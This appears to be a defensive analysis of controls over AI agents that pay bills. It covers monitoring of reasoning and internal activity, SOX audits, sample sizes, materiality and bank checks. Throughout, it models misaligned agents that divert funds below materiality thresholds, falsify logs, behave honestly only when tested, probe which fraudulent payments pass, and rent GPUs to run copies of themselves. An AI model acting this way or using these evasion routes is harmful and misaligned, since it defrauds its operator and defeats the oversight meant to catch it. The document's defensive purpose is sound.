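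Anomaly detection flags payments that look unusual compared with past ones, so it doesn't need a rule for each kind of fraud. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the example company's agents make 8,000 payments a month, of which eight are diversions. A detector that catches six of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 86 alarms, 80 of them false. At 20 minutes each, investigating them would take about 29 hours a month, which is manageable. If the investigators get bored and close alarms without checking them, the detector adds little.

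The detector also learns what is normal from the agents' own history, so an agent that has paid the false cleaner $4,900 every month since it started work will look normal. Comparing agents helps if only one of them is diverting money, but 200 agents running on the same model could all divert money in the same way.

The evidence from human fraud is encouraging but hard to interpret. ACFE found that organisations that proactively monitored and analysed their data had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for the others, and detected frauds after nine months, compared with 16. But automated monitoring was the first to detect only 3% of the frauds, even though 49% of the victims had proactive monitoring and analysis. Some of the benefit may have come through auditors and managers who used the data. Organisations with monitoring may also have been more careful to begin with.

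### Logs and the agent's written reasoning

The closest substitute for a suspicious colleague is a monitor that reads what the agent writes as it works, including its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that a weaker model monitors a stronger agent better, and gains more from extra thinking time, when it can read this reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also helped.

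The study suggests that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power overall, but that may be worthwhile for an agent that pays bills.

OpenAI says its current system for this kind of monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face in July (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The system wasn't running at the time, so this is OpenAI's judgment. Even if OpenAI is right, an agent can spend its monthly allowance in much less than a day.

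Agents' records of their own actions aren't fully reliable. METR found that agents successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would read the transcripts. Henry points out that METR couldn't rule out having missed better falsifications. These agents were trying to beat a hacking test, so the 7% isn't an estimate for payables agents. But a payables agent that knows auditors read its log could have a similar motive.

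A company can check an AI agent's spending as it checks cash, by keeping a second record and reconciling the two. The payment system records every request it receives in a log the agent can't edit. If the agent's log shows 37 payments and the payment system's log shows 38, someone should investigate the missing one. Reconciliation exposes false reports of what the agent did, but not of why it did it, because only the agent recorded its reasons.

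Reading the logs is also expensive. METR's investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, more than a single agent at the example company could spend in a year. The company would normally read the reasoning only for payments that another check had flagged and for random samples of the rest. It should also ask vendors how long they keep old models available. Henry notes that METR had no way to question the main model in the July incident, and a company would also be unable to question a model that its vendor had retired.

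Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and that some of the most useful ones could degrade. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two recent examples. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent can plan a false supplier without writing anything down, reviewers would have only its actions to examine.

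### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look at the numbers inside a model while it runs, often with a probe, a small program that learns which patterns in those numbers go with a particular behaviour. Probes appeal for auditing because they don't rely on the agent's explanation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a better score, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

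Such a probe might catch an agent that marks undelivered chairs as received to clear its queue, because that resembles cheating on a test. It probably wouldn't react to an agent that mistakes a false invoice for a real one and pays it. An agent that diverts money to pursue its own long-term aims might produce a different signal, and researchers have few real examples to learn it from.

Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to hold a payment and check it, but the bank reconciliation is still needed when there is no alarm.

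Most companies couldn't run these monitors themselves. Reading a model's internal activity requires its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and vendors of closed models keep those private. The vendor could run the monitor, but it wouldn't have the warehouse's count or know whether anyone had cleaned the office. It would have to tell the customer promptly which payments the monitor had flagged, and the customer would have to check them against its own records.

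## Sarbanes-Oxley audits and professional guidance, 2024 to 2026

A company that checks its own agents may miss failures it does not want to find. At most large US public companies, an outside auditor also tests the controls over financial reporting each year and reports the result to investors. But the auditor is checking whether the financial statements are reliable, and an agent can divert a lot of money without making them materially wrong.

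### What sections 302 and 404 require

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every quarterly and annual report that the financial statements fairly present the company's position and that the two officers are responsible for its controls. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any significant control weakness, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or other employees with a significant role in those controls.

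Read literally, the duty to report small frauds doesn't cover AI agents. If a clerk who reconciles the accounts steals $5,000, the executives have to tell the auditor. If an agent doing the same job diverts $5,000 on its own, no manager or employee has committed fraud, so the executives have to report only the control weakness, and only if it is significant. A cautious company would report both the diversion and the weakness.

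Under Section 404(a), managers assess the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) once a year and publish their conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the auditor tests ICFR and gives a separate opinion on it. The table uses thresholds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020. A company's float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold.

| Company | Executives certify (302) | Managers assess controls (404(a)) | Auditor tests controls (404(b)) |
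| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, with none of the exemptions below | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public, float under $75 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public, revenue under $100 million and float under $700 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emerging growth company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newly public, first annual report | Yes | No | No |
| Private | No | No | No |

An emerging growth company is, roughly, one that went public within the last five years and has annual revenue below $1.235 billion. The example company, with revenue of $1 billion, could therefore go public, let 200 agents make payments, and have no auditor's opinion on its controls for up to five years, as long as its float stayed below $700 million. It would still have an ordinary audit of its financial statements, in which the auditor has to understand the controls but often doesn't have to test whether they work.

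### When theft counts

The SEC's definition of ICFR covers theft. The controls must give reasonable assurance that the company will prevent, or promptly detect, unauthorised use of its assets that could have a material effect on the financial statements. Smaller thefts mostly fall outside the definition.

A theft that nobody discovers may still leave the main figures correct. Suppose an agent pays $4,900 a month to the cleaning company that doesn't exist. Over a year, the ledger records $58,800 of expense and the bank balance falls by the same amount. Reported profit and cash are both correct, and the only error is that the theft is recorded as office maintenance.

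An auditor can still report a serious gap in controls before anyone exploits it, because a material weakness requires only a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error. If the example company's agents could both make payments and post ledger entries with nobody reviewing either, they could divert $5 million in a month and record it as equipment. The auditor could report that gap as a material weakness even if no money were missing.

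### How an auditor tests a control

AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for these audits, has the auditor start with the accounts where a material error is most likely and choose the controls that matter most to them. For the payables department, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The auditor follows one purchase, such as the 40 chairs, from the request to the ledger. Accountants call this a walkthrough.
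2. The auditor judges each chosen control's design. If competent people with the right authority performed the control as written, would it prevent or detect a material error?
3. The auditor tests the control's operation by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating some of the checks.
4. If a control failed, the auditor considers how large an error could have got through and whether another control would have caught it.

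Some of the worst problems with agents are design problems, which the auditor can find without a large sample. An agent that can edit supplier records and release payments has conflicting duties even if its last 1,000 payments were all correct. The auditor should find this in a walkthrough if it covers the agent's permissions in every system.

The PCAOB doesn't let auditors conclude that a control works just from asking the people who perform it. Auditors shouldn't rely only on an agent's explanation of its own payments either, however detailed it is.

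The PCAOB also doesn't set a sample size. By a common rule of thumb, auditors examine one item for an annual manual control, two to five for a monthly one, and 25 to 60 for one that staff perform many times a day.

### Why one test can be enough for a fixed rule

Auditors can test a bot's script, or any other fixed rule, with very few items. If the matching software allows a 2% tolerance on the $4,800 chair order, the auditor can submit a bill for $4,896, which the software should pass, and one for $4,897, which it should block. If it handles both correctly, the result holds until someone changes the program or its settings.

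The auditor therefore also tests the controls over who can change the software. If those controls work and the rule hasn't changed since it was last tested, the PCAOB allows the auditor to rely on that test in later years, a practice called benchmarking.

Auditors can't take the same shortcut with an agent. A Deloitte specialist quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* says that AI can give very inconsistent outputs even from the same prompt, whereas auditors are used to processes with consistent steps and results. Making the agent's answers repeatable wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that always stops one $4,897 bill might still pass another that comes with a persuasive note about delivery charges.

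A company can make the audit cheaper by not relying on the agent as a control. If a fixed rule outside the agent checks the amount and the bank account number, the auditor can test that rule on a few items and treat the agent much like a clerk who prepares the paperwork.

### How much a clean sample proves

If a company does rely on an agent, its auditor has to sample. Suppose the agents divert a fraction *p* of payments, and the auditor picks *n* payments at random and would recognise any diversion among them. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest diversion rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

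**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n***

For 60 payments, the bound is 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, the sample would have contained at least one diverted payment more than 95% of the time. The last column of this table applies each bound to a company whose agents make 1,000 payments a month of $5,000 each.

| Clean payments in the sample | Upper bound on the diversion rate | Monthly diversion at that rate |
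| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% | $565,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | $244,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $500 |

These bounds are upper limits, and the agents may well be diverting nothing. But a company would need about 30,000 clean payments to show that its agents divert less than one in 10,000, and this company makes only 12,000 a year. If the auditor finds one bad payment among the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%.

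Auditors accept a sample of 60 items when people do the work because they also know roughly how clerks make mistakes. A clerk who checks 60 bills properly probably checks most of the others properly. Auditors have less basis for assuming this about an agent.

A random sample is a particularly weak test of whether an agent stops bad bills. If 1% of incoming bills are bad, there is a 55% chance that a random sample of 60 contains none, so an agent that approved every bill would probably show no errors. The auditor instead needs to test the agent on bills with known faults. If the agent is given 60 such bills and stops them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 4.9% of faults of the kinds tested.

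The sample must also come from one version of the agent. If a vendor updates the model halfway through the year, the auditor may have only 30 payments from each version. The bound for each is 9.5%, unless the auditor has good reason to think the two versions behave alike.

These calculations hold only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Suppose a misaligned agent recognises 90% of test invoices and handles those honestly. Only about six of 60 clean tests are then informative, and the true failure rate could be as high as 49%. If the agent recognises every test, the results put no upper limit on its failure rate in live work.

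Sampling past payments avoids much of this problem, because an agent paying a bill in March can't know which payments an auditor will choose at random in October. But at least some of the payments must be chosen at random, and the supporting documents must come from banks and suppliers, not from the agent.

### Guidance in 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, the PCAOB adopted binding amendments on how auditors use software to analyse electronic records. They apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies with calendar financial years will first see them in their 2026 audits. If an auditor's software flags unusual items, the auditor must consider whether they point to misstatements or control weaknesses.

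The amendments also cover electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to its auditor, such as a bank statement. The auditor must evaluate whether the information is reliable, which includes either checking it for changes or testing the company's controls over it. This rule would help against an AI agent that downloads a bank statement and removes a payment before anyone sees it, though the PCAOB didn't write it for AI agents.

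A month later, PCAOB staff described their conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. Audit firms were using it mainly for administrative work and research, and most companies were at an early stage of using it. The staff stressed human supervision but imposed no new requirements. The review dealt largely with tools that draft and summarise text, which raise different problems from an agent that pays bills.

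In a 2024 handbook, KPMG suggests that companies identify the AI tools they use in financial reporting, work out where each one could cause an error, and adapt their controls to those risks. The handbook lists tools that process transactions separately from tools that carry out controls. An agent that enters invoices and also matches them to orders does both, so its mistakes in one job could spread to the other.

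Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant at the SEC, named risk assessments and the ability to retrace an AI system's steps as key safeguards. She was speaking at a conference, and her remarks are not SEC rules.

In October 2025, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants, published questions and answers on technology in audits. According to RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025), they cover whether auditing standards permit automated tools and how auditors can analyse whole populations of transactions. The answers aren't authoritative, so auditors can use another approach that meets the standards.

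### Guidance in 2026

COSO's guidance on generative AI, published in February 2026, remains the most detailed for companies designing their own controls. In June, SEC staff indicated that they wouldn't add prescriptive guidance for now because the technology was changing too fast. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that they might instead issue reminders about using AI appropriately. The risks they were considering included made-up outputs, bias, changes in a model's performance over time, and the difficulty of explaining its outputs. Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, issued a framework the same month but can't require companies to follow it.

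The AICPA's practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, followed in October. A practice aid suggests how auditors might meet existing standards and doesn't add requirements. This one advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, either directly in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). That should include an AI purchasing agent outside the finance department, because its orders eventually become bills.

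According to the practice aid, auditors should also consider the quality of the AI system's data and whether their own team needs specialists. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*, adds that the person leading an audit should understand the AI tools the team uses and confirm that the audit firm has approved them. These steps are sensible but don't specify how many of an agent's payments an auditor should test. The AICPA plans to add more detail on assessing the risk of material misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI, and advice on how many payments to test would belong there.

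Bacudo also mentions AICPA guidance on how a service provider's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines the provider's controls. Companies use SOC 1 reports as evidence about outsourced work that affects their financial statements, while SOC 2 reports cover areas such as security and privacy. A clean SOC 2 report on a model vendor would be some evidence that outsiders can't easily break into the vendor's systems, but not that its model matches invoices correctly.

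On December 3, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not systems far beyond human ability. President Trump had been trying to rebrand AI with the term and had said that the SEC planned to make it mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (Bramwell, 2026), published days earlier.

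Hohl's main point is that managers remain responsible for their financial statements and controls, and can't pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), he also tells companies to govern AI tools through their existing control frameworks. The report says he accepts that AI can help find unusual transactions, but warns that its opacity, variable outputs and ability to act alone can lead to errors and fraud.

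Hohl also says companies should review AI outputs more closely until they have shown that a system is reliable. They may then gradually stop checking every output in real time, but they can't remove human oversight, and managers stay responsible for how the system is designed, used and monitored. Hohl calls overreliance on AI a failure of human accountability.

A statement like this doesn't create new legal duties, though the duties it describes are already binding. It would make blaming a vendor's update for diverted payments harder for the example company. It is less useful for deciding when an agent's record justifies lighter supervision. A company could reasonably cite 60 clean payments as enough, or 30,000, and the choice matters because Hohl relies on closer human review until then. That review may be weak if an approver has 72 seconds per payment.

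### UK and international guidance

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has concentrated on auditors' own tools. Its *AI in audit* (2025) includes an example of an audit firm using AI to test journal entries, and advises firms to keep their documentation proportionate. For example, an auditor who checks all of a tool's outputs against the original sources may need to document less about the tool. The same reasoning applies to a company's controls, since an agent's internal workings matter less when someone checks its results against independent records.

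A change to the UK's corporate governance code asks boards to declare whether their material controls worked effectively at the year's end, for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026. Material controls include operational and compliance controls as well as reporting controls, so a board could decide that its limits on payment agents are material even if a failure wouldn't distort the accounts. However, a company may depart from the code if it explains why, and the code doesn't require an auditor to test the declaration.

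International auditing standards require auditors to understand a client's systems and controls well enough to assess the risk of material misstatement. *IRBA Guidance on the Use of AI in Audits*, a summary of advice from South Africa's audit regulator, applies this to companies that use AI in financial reporting. It lists missing audit trails, poor governance and outputs nobody can explain among the risks auditors have to assess. Auditors therefore have to consider a client's agents, but the guidance doesn't prescribe particular controls over them.

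### Whether auditors need more specific rules

Few people in these debates ask for a detailed rulebook. They disagree more about whether the existing principles are enough. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind on technology. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Ho wanted principles-based guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality. CalCPA, California's association of accountants, likewise notes that auditors widely use AI tools but that older standards still largely govern them.

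The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, goes into more detail. Its framework has 16 components, including human control, vendor risk, testing and independent challenge by internal auditors. It also gives examples of how to sort AI systems and agents into risk tiers. It covers payments, but it is for examining banks, so it doesn't apply to a furniture buyer's payables department.

One argument for relying on principles is that detailed rules go out of date. Rules written after the PCAOB's 2024 review would probably have been designed for chat tools. Detailed rules can also lead auditors to do a lot of work that achieves little. The PCAOB's first standard for auditing ICFR, from 2004, drew so many complaints about cost and excessive testing that the PCAOB replaced it in 2007 with the more flexible standard that auditors use now. Also, if a rule specified exactly which payments to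 test, a misaligned agent could learn which ones to avoid.

The main problem with principles alone is that they allow very different amounts of evidence. One auditor could examine 25 of an agent's payments and another 3,000, and both could reasonably believe they had followed the standard. If neither found a diverted payment, a diversion rate of up to 11.3% would remain plausible after the smaller sample, compared with 0.1% after the larger one. Both auditors could issue the same opinion, and investors couldn't tell which one had more evidence behind it.

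A narrow rule could fix this without prescribing any technology. Where a company relies on an agent to release or check payments, the rule could require the auditor to tell the audit committee the highest failure rate consistent with the test results, and to test again after a significant change to the model or prompt. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 payments per version, so four versions in a year would require testing 1,200 payments, or 400 hours of work at 20 minutes each. That workload would give companies a good reason to use fixed rules for their most important payment controls.

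## How much loss the controls tolerate

An auditor's tests can establish an upper bound on how often an agent diverts money, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. US securities law requires public companies to have controls that provide reasonable assurance and financial statements free of material errors, and both standards allow some loss.

### Reasonable assurance and the cost of control

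The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate records "in reasonable detail". It also requires accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, management has authorised transactions and the company records them well enough to prepare proper financial statements. An agent that pays $4,900 to a fake cleaning company acts without authorisation, even if it records the payment neatly.

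The Act defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) explains that this test doesn't depend on whether an amount is material. But when Congress added this definition in 1988, the committee responsible said that reasonableness means weighing several factors, including the cost of complying. Harold Williams, then the SEC's chairman, had made a similar point in 1981: "Thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds."

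Auditors use the same phrase more narrowly, to mean assurance that the financial statements contain no material error. A company can therefore satisfy its auditor and still fall short of the legal test. Suppose the example company's agents lose $100,000 a year through a gap that a $2,000 software rule would close. The loss is 0.2% of pre-tax profit, so the auditor might treat it as immaterial, but a prudent manager would pay for the rule.

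### Materiality and the 5% rule of thumb

An error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This standard is hard to apply to a ledger, so many accountants start with a percentage. Under the most common rule of thumb, an error of less than 5%, usually of profit, is immaterial unless the circumstances are especially bad, such as theft by senior managers.

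FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes SEC chairman Arthur Levitt's complaint that companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then excused them as too small to matter. The staff bulletin that followed in August 1999 considers a company whose errors overstate net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor call this immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accept 5% as a first step, but write that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

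According to the SEC staff, a small error may be material if it hides a fall in earnings, turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, triggers a manager's bonus or conceals an unlawful transaction. Companies have to consider their errors both individually and together. They can't excuse a material overstatement of revenue by pointing to an equal overstatement of expenses.

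Managers often tolerate larger errors than the rule of thumb allows. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines companies' correspondence with the SEC about errors in their accounts. In most cases, managers judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in more than one period. They usually admitted this and argued that other measures mattered more. The SEC had queried these cases, so they may not be typical.

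### Diverting $2.4 million without crossing the line

Five percent of the example company's $50 million pre-tax profit is $2.5 million. Its agents may spend $60 million a year, so they could divert 4% of that, or $2.4 million, and stay just under that threshold. Each of the 200 agents would have to take only $1,000 of its $25,000 allowance each month. Anyone who can read the company's published accounts, including an agent, can work out the threshold.

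The auditor might not ignore the money even if it stayed under the line. If the agents recorded the $2.4 million as office maintenance, reported profit would still be correct. But if they recorded it as equipment and the company reported a profit of $50 million, the true profit would be about $47.6 million. If analysts had expected $49 million, the false entries would have hidden a failure to meet expectations, which SEC staff list among the reasons to treat a small error as material. If this continued for three years, the balance sheet could include $7.2 million of equipment that doesn't exist, less any depreciation.

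Auditors also leave a margin for errors they haven't found. They commonly plan their tests using a lower threshold, 50% to 75% of the overall one, which here would be about $1.3 million to $1.9 million.

Even if the $2.4 million was immaterial, the company might have to report a material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, in internal control over financial reporting that creates a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement of its annual or interim financial statements. The company probably has one if the agents recorded $2.4 million of false equipment but could as easily have recorded $10 million. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those overseeing the company's reporting. The auditor reports it to the audit committee but not to investors.

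Under the PCAOB's audit standard, an auditor must treat a deficiency as an indicator of a material weakness if it might prevent prudent officials from concluding that they have reasonable assurance about how the company records its transactions. Fraud of any size by senior management is another indicator. An agent with a finance chief's powers isn't senior management in the ordinary sense, so an auditor would have to apply that indicator by analogy.

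Most theft by employees already falls below the example company's line. Only 20% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 study cost $1 million or more, and the share among all frauds is probably smaller, because each examiner reported their largest recent case.

### Estimating the loss that remains

A company can estimate what it will lose after all its controls have done their work:

**yearly loss = yearly spending × share the agents try to divert × share that passes every check × share not recovered**

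The first four rows of this table use the joint miss rates for two checkers that each miss 5% of bad payments. The share of bad payments that gets past both checkers is 0.25% if their errors are independent and 3.1% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

| Share of the $60 million the agents try to divert | Share that passes | Share not recovered | Yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.25% | 100% | $15,000 |
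| 10% | 3.1% | 100% | $186,000 |
| 10% | 3.1% | 70% | $130,000 |
| 100% | 3.1% | 100% | $1.86 million |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | $6 million |

The 70% in the third row is a guess based on human fraud. Of the organisations in ACFE's study, 15% recovered all of their loss and 29% recovered part of it. If the partial recoveries averaged half, victims recovered about 30% overall and lost the other 70%, counting each case equally.

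A company can use the estimate to apply Williams's advice. Its agents make at least 12,000 payments a year if they spend everything, and a person reviewing each one for five minutes would need 1,000 hours, which costs $60,000 at $60 an hour. If the person catches 80% of the bad payments that passed the other checks, the review prevents about $149,000 in losses a year at a 3.1% miss rate, well above its cost, but only $12,000 at a 0.25% miss rate, where a prudent official would skip it.

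In the fourth row, the loss stays below $2.5 million even if the agents try to divert every dollar. This holds only if the 3.1% stays the same when they do.

### When the agent learns which payments pass

A misaligned agent may learn which false payments get through and then make only those. If the controls always stop 19 of 20 kinds of false payment and always pass the other, an agent that spreads its attempts evenly gets 5% of them through. An agent that tries each kind in turn finds the one that works after ten or eleven attempts on average, and can then use only that kind. The blocked attempts don't count against its spending limit. If all the attempted payments are of the kind that works, the loss is $6 million, or 12% of pre-tax profit (last row of the table), although an auditor who tested all 20 kinds would still measure a miss rate of 5%.

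The company can make this kind of learning harder by treating blocked payments as warnings. If it suspends an agent after three blocked attempts, the agent has a 15% chance of finding the gap before then. However, if all 200 agents tried this separately, about 30 would find it, so the company should also look for patterns in blocked payments across all its agents. It would have to allow for honest mistakes, which the controls also block.

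The cost calculation also changes if agents might learn to pass the other checks. The $60,000 review wasn't worth buying when it saved only $12,000 a year. In a year when the agents knew how to pass those checks, it would save $4.8 million, provided the reviewer still caught 80% of the bad payments. The review would pay for itself if the chance of such a year were above about 1%. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the chance is above or below that threshold, so prudent officials could disagree about whether to pay for the review.

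### The claim that organisations lose 5% of revenue

A company comparing losses like these with the fraud it already suffers will most likely find ACFE's estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. Applied to world output, that rate comes to more than $5.5 trillion a year.

The percentage comes from a survey reported in ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), in which more than 2,000 fraud examiners estimated what share of revenue a typical organisation loses. It is the median of their answers and was not calculated from companies' accounts. ACFE describes it as a general estimate based on the examiners' opinions.

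The examiners know a lot about fraud, and any figure based only on discovered cases would be too low. But investigating fraud for a living may lead them to overestimate how common it is. In the 2026 survey, 29% had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. The estimate is also suspiciously stable. Security Magazine's *Organizations Worldwide Lose 5 Percent of Revenues to Fraud* (2010) reported the same 5%, yet the median loss in ACFE's cases fell from $150,000 in its 2016 report to $104,000 in 2026. The loss per case and the share of revenue lost needn't move together, but some examiners may be repeating a figure they have read.

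For the example company, 5% of revenue would be $50 million, as much as its entire pre-tax profit. A loss that large isn't impossible, but a company that believed it was losing that much should be spending far more on controls than most companies do.

*The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), by ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration, reports lower numbers from a survey. Employees and directors gave their own company's revenue and its known losses from all fraud, including fraud by outsiders. The median loss was 1.07% of revenue in 2023 and 1.06% in 2024. Respondents' median estimate for a typical public company, including undetected fraud, was 2.5%. Directors and audit committee members said 2%, employees 3%, and outsiders such as consultants and regulators 4%. The Center for Audit Quality's *How the Fraud Risk Landscape Is Evolving* compares these figures with ACFE's 5% and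 calls the picture they give more nuanced.

Even the 1% estimate may be too high. Only 396 responses were usable, they were anonymous, and many came from fraud examiners and internal auditors, whose employers may have more fraud than most. A rate of 1.06% of revenue would mean that the example company knew of $10.6 million in fraud a year, more than four times its 5% threshold.

Retailers and card companies have better data, because shops count their stock and customers dispute charges they don't recognise. The National Retail Federation's survey of US retailers put missing stock at 1.6% of sales in 2022, although that includes shoplifting, damage and counting errors. In recent years the Nilson Report, a payments newsletter, has put worldwide card fraud at six to seven cents per $100 spent. The table applies each rate to the $60 million that the agents can spend. The comparison is rough,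 because most of the rates are shares of revenue or sales, not spending.

| Loss rate | Basis | Applied to $60 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.065% | Card fraud, worldwide | $39,000 |
| 1.06% | Known fraud at US public companies, from the survey by ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration | $636,000 |
| 1.6% | Missing stock at US retailers | $960,000 |
| 2.5% | Respondents' estimate for US public companies, same survey | $1.5 million |
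| 5% | Examiners' opinion, from ACFE | $3 million |

The residual loss of $186,000 is 0.31% of the agents' spending, nearly five times the card rate but well below the others. A finance chief could fairly call it normal. The examiners' 5% is a poor benchmark because almost any plausible loss from agents would look normal against it.

### Who else has to tolerate the loss

For ordinary theft, there is a decent case for letting the company decide how much loss to tolerate. It bears most of the loss and pays for the controls, so it has good reason to balance the two. Its shareholders can spread their risk by owning other companies. If the thief spends the money on something like a car, other people are not much worse off.

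The argument is weaker when the recipient can use the money to harm other people, because the company saves the full cost of a control it doesn't buy but bears only part of the damage. Materiality can't correct this, because it is about what matters to investors, and the SEC staff's guidance excludes anything that matters to them for non-financial reasons.

Computing capacity is the clearest example, since an AI agent could use it to run copies of itself or of another model. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median rental prices for early November 2026. The H100, B200 and B300 are Nvidia chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the B300 is the newest. Customers get reserved prices by committing to rent for a period.

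| Chip and terms | Price per chip per hour | Chips that $2.4 million rents for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | 70 |
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | 84 |
| B200, on demand | $7.99 | 34 |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | 29 |
| B300, reserved | $5.02 | 55 |

Seventy H100s would fill almost nine standard servers of eight chips each. That is far too few to train a leading AI model, but enough to run several copies of a large model with downloadable weights all year. An agent that needed the computing power sooner could instead rent about 850 H100s for a month, but it might not find that many, since only 30% of the H100 listings in Sarı's data showed confirmed availability.

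Smaller losses could still pay for some GPUs. The residual loss of $186,000 would cover renting about five H100s for a year, and $15,000 would cover one for less than half a year. A single agent could rent eight H100s for a month for about $23,000, which is within its $25,000 limit.

The amount of agent work a given sum buys may change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Rising chip rental prices have offset some of this gain. In Sarı's index, the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026.

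A percentage threshold also allows larger thefts at larger companies, although the harm that stolen money can do doesn't depend on whose it was. For a company with $50 billion in pre-tax profit, a 5% threshold would be $2.5 billion, enough to rent about 73,000 H100s for a year at the same on-demand price. The company would notice a loss that large for other reasons, but it might have little financial reason to look for a loss of $2.4 million, which would be about 0.005% of its profit.

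For purchases that could harm others, a fixed dollar limit therefore makes more sense than a limit set as a share of profit. A company could cap the computing its agents buy outside approved projects at, say, $10,000 a month in total, and have a person check what the computing was used for each time. That check might cost more than the company could expect it to save, so a manager who considered only the company's own costs and losses would probably skip it.

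## Banks and card networks as an independent check

A bank can refuse a payment that has passed all of the company's internal controls. Its checks run on its own computers, so an agent that gains administrator rights in the company's accounting system still can't switch them off. The bank also has information the company lacks, such as the name on the receiving account, how old the account is and who else pays into it. Suppose 40 of the example company's agents each sent $4,900 to the same account under 40 supplier names. The company's ledger would show 40 ordinary payments, while the receiving bank would see $196,000 arrive in an account that might be a week old.

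A bank can also restrict an agent regardless of what the agent's owner has allowed. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect models such as ChatGPT and Claude to its investment platform. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that users had to approve each trade and that the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

The bank is no longer an independent check if an agent can change the bank's settings through the company's login. A company's administrator can often add payees, raise limits and appoint approvers in the bank's portal. The company should ask the bank to accept such changes only from two named people, and no agent should have access to their logins.

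### What each control catches

When the company pays for its chairs, a payee-name check works as follows:

1. The company enters the supplier's name and account number.
2. Its bank sends both to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with its own records and replies that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match.
4. The company sees the reply and decides whether to send the money.

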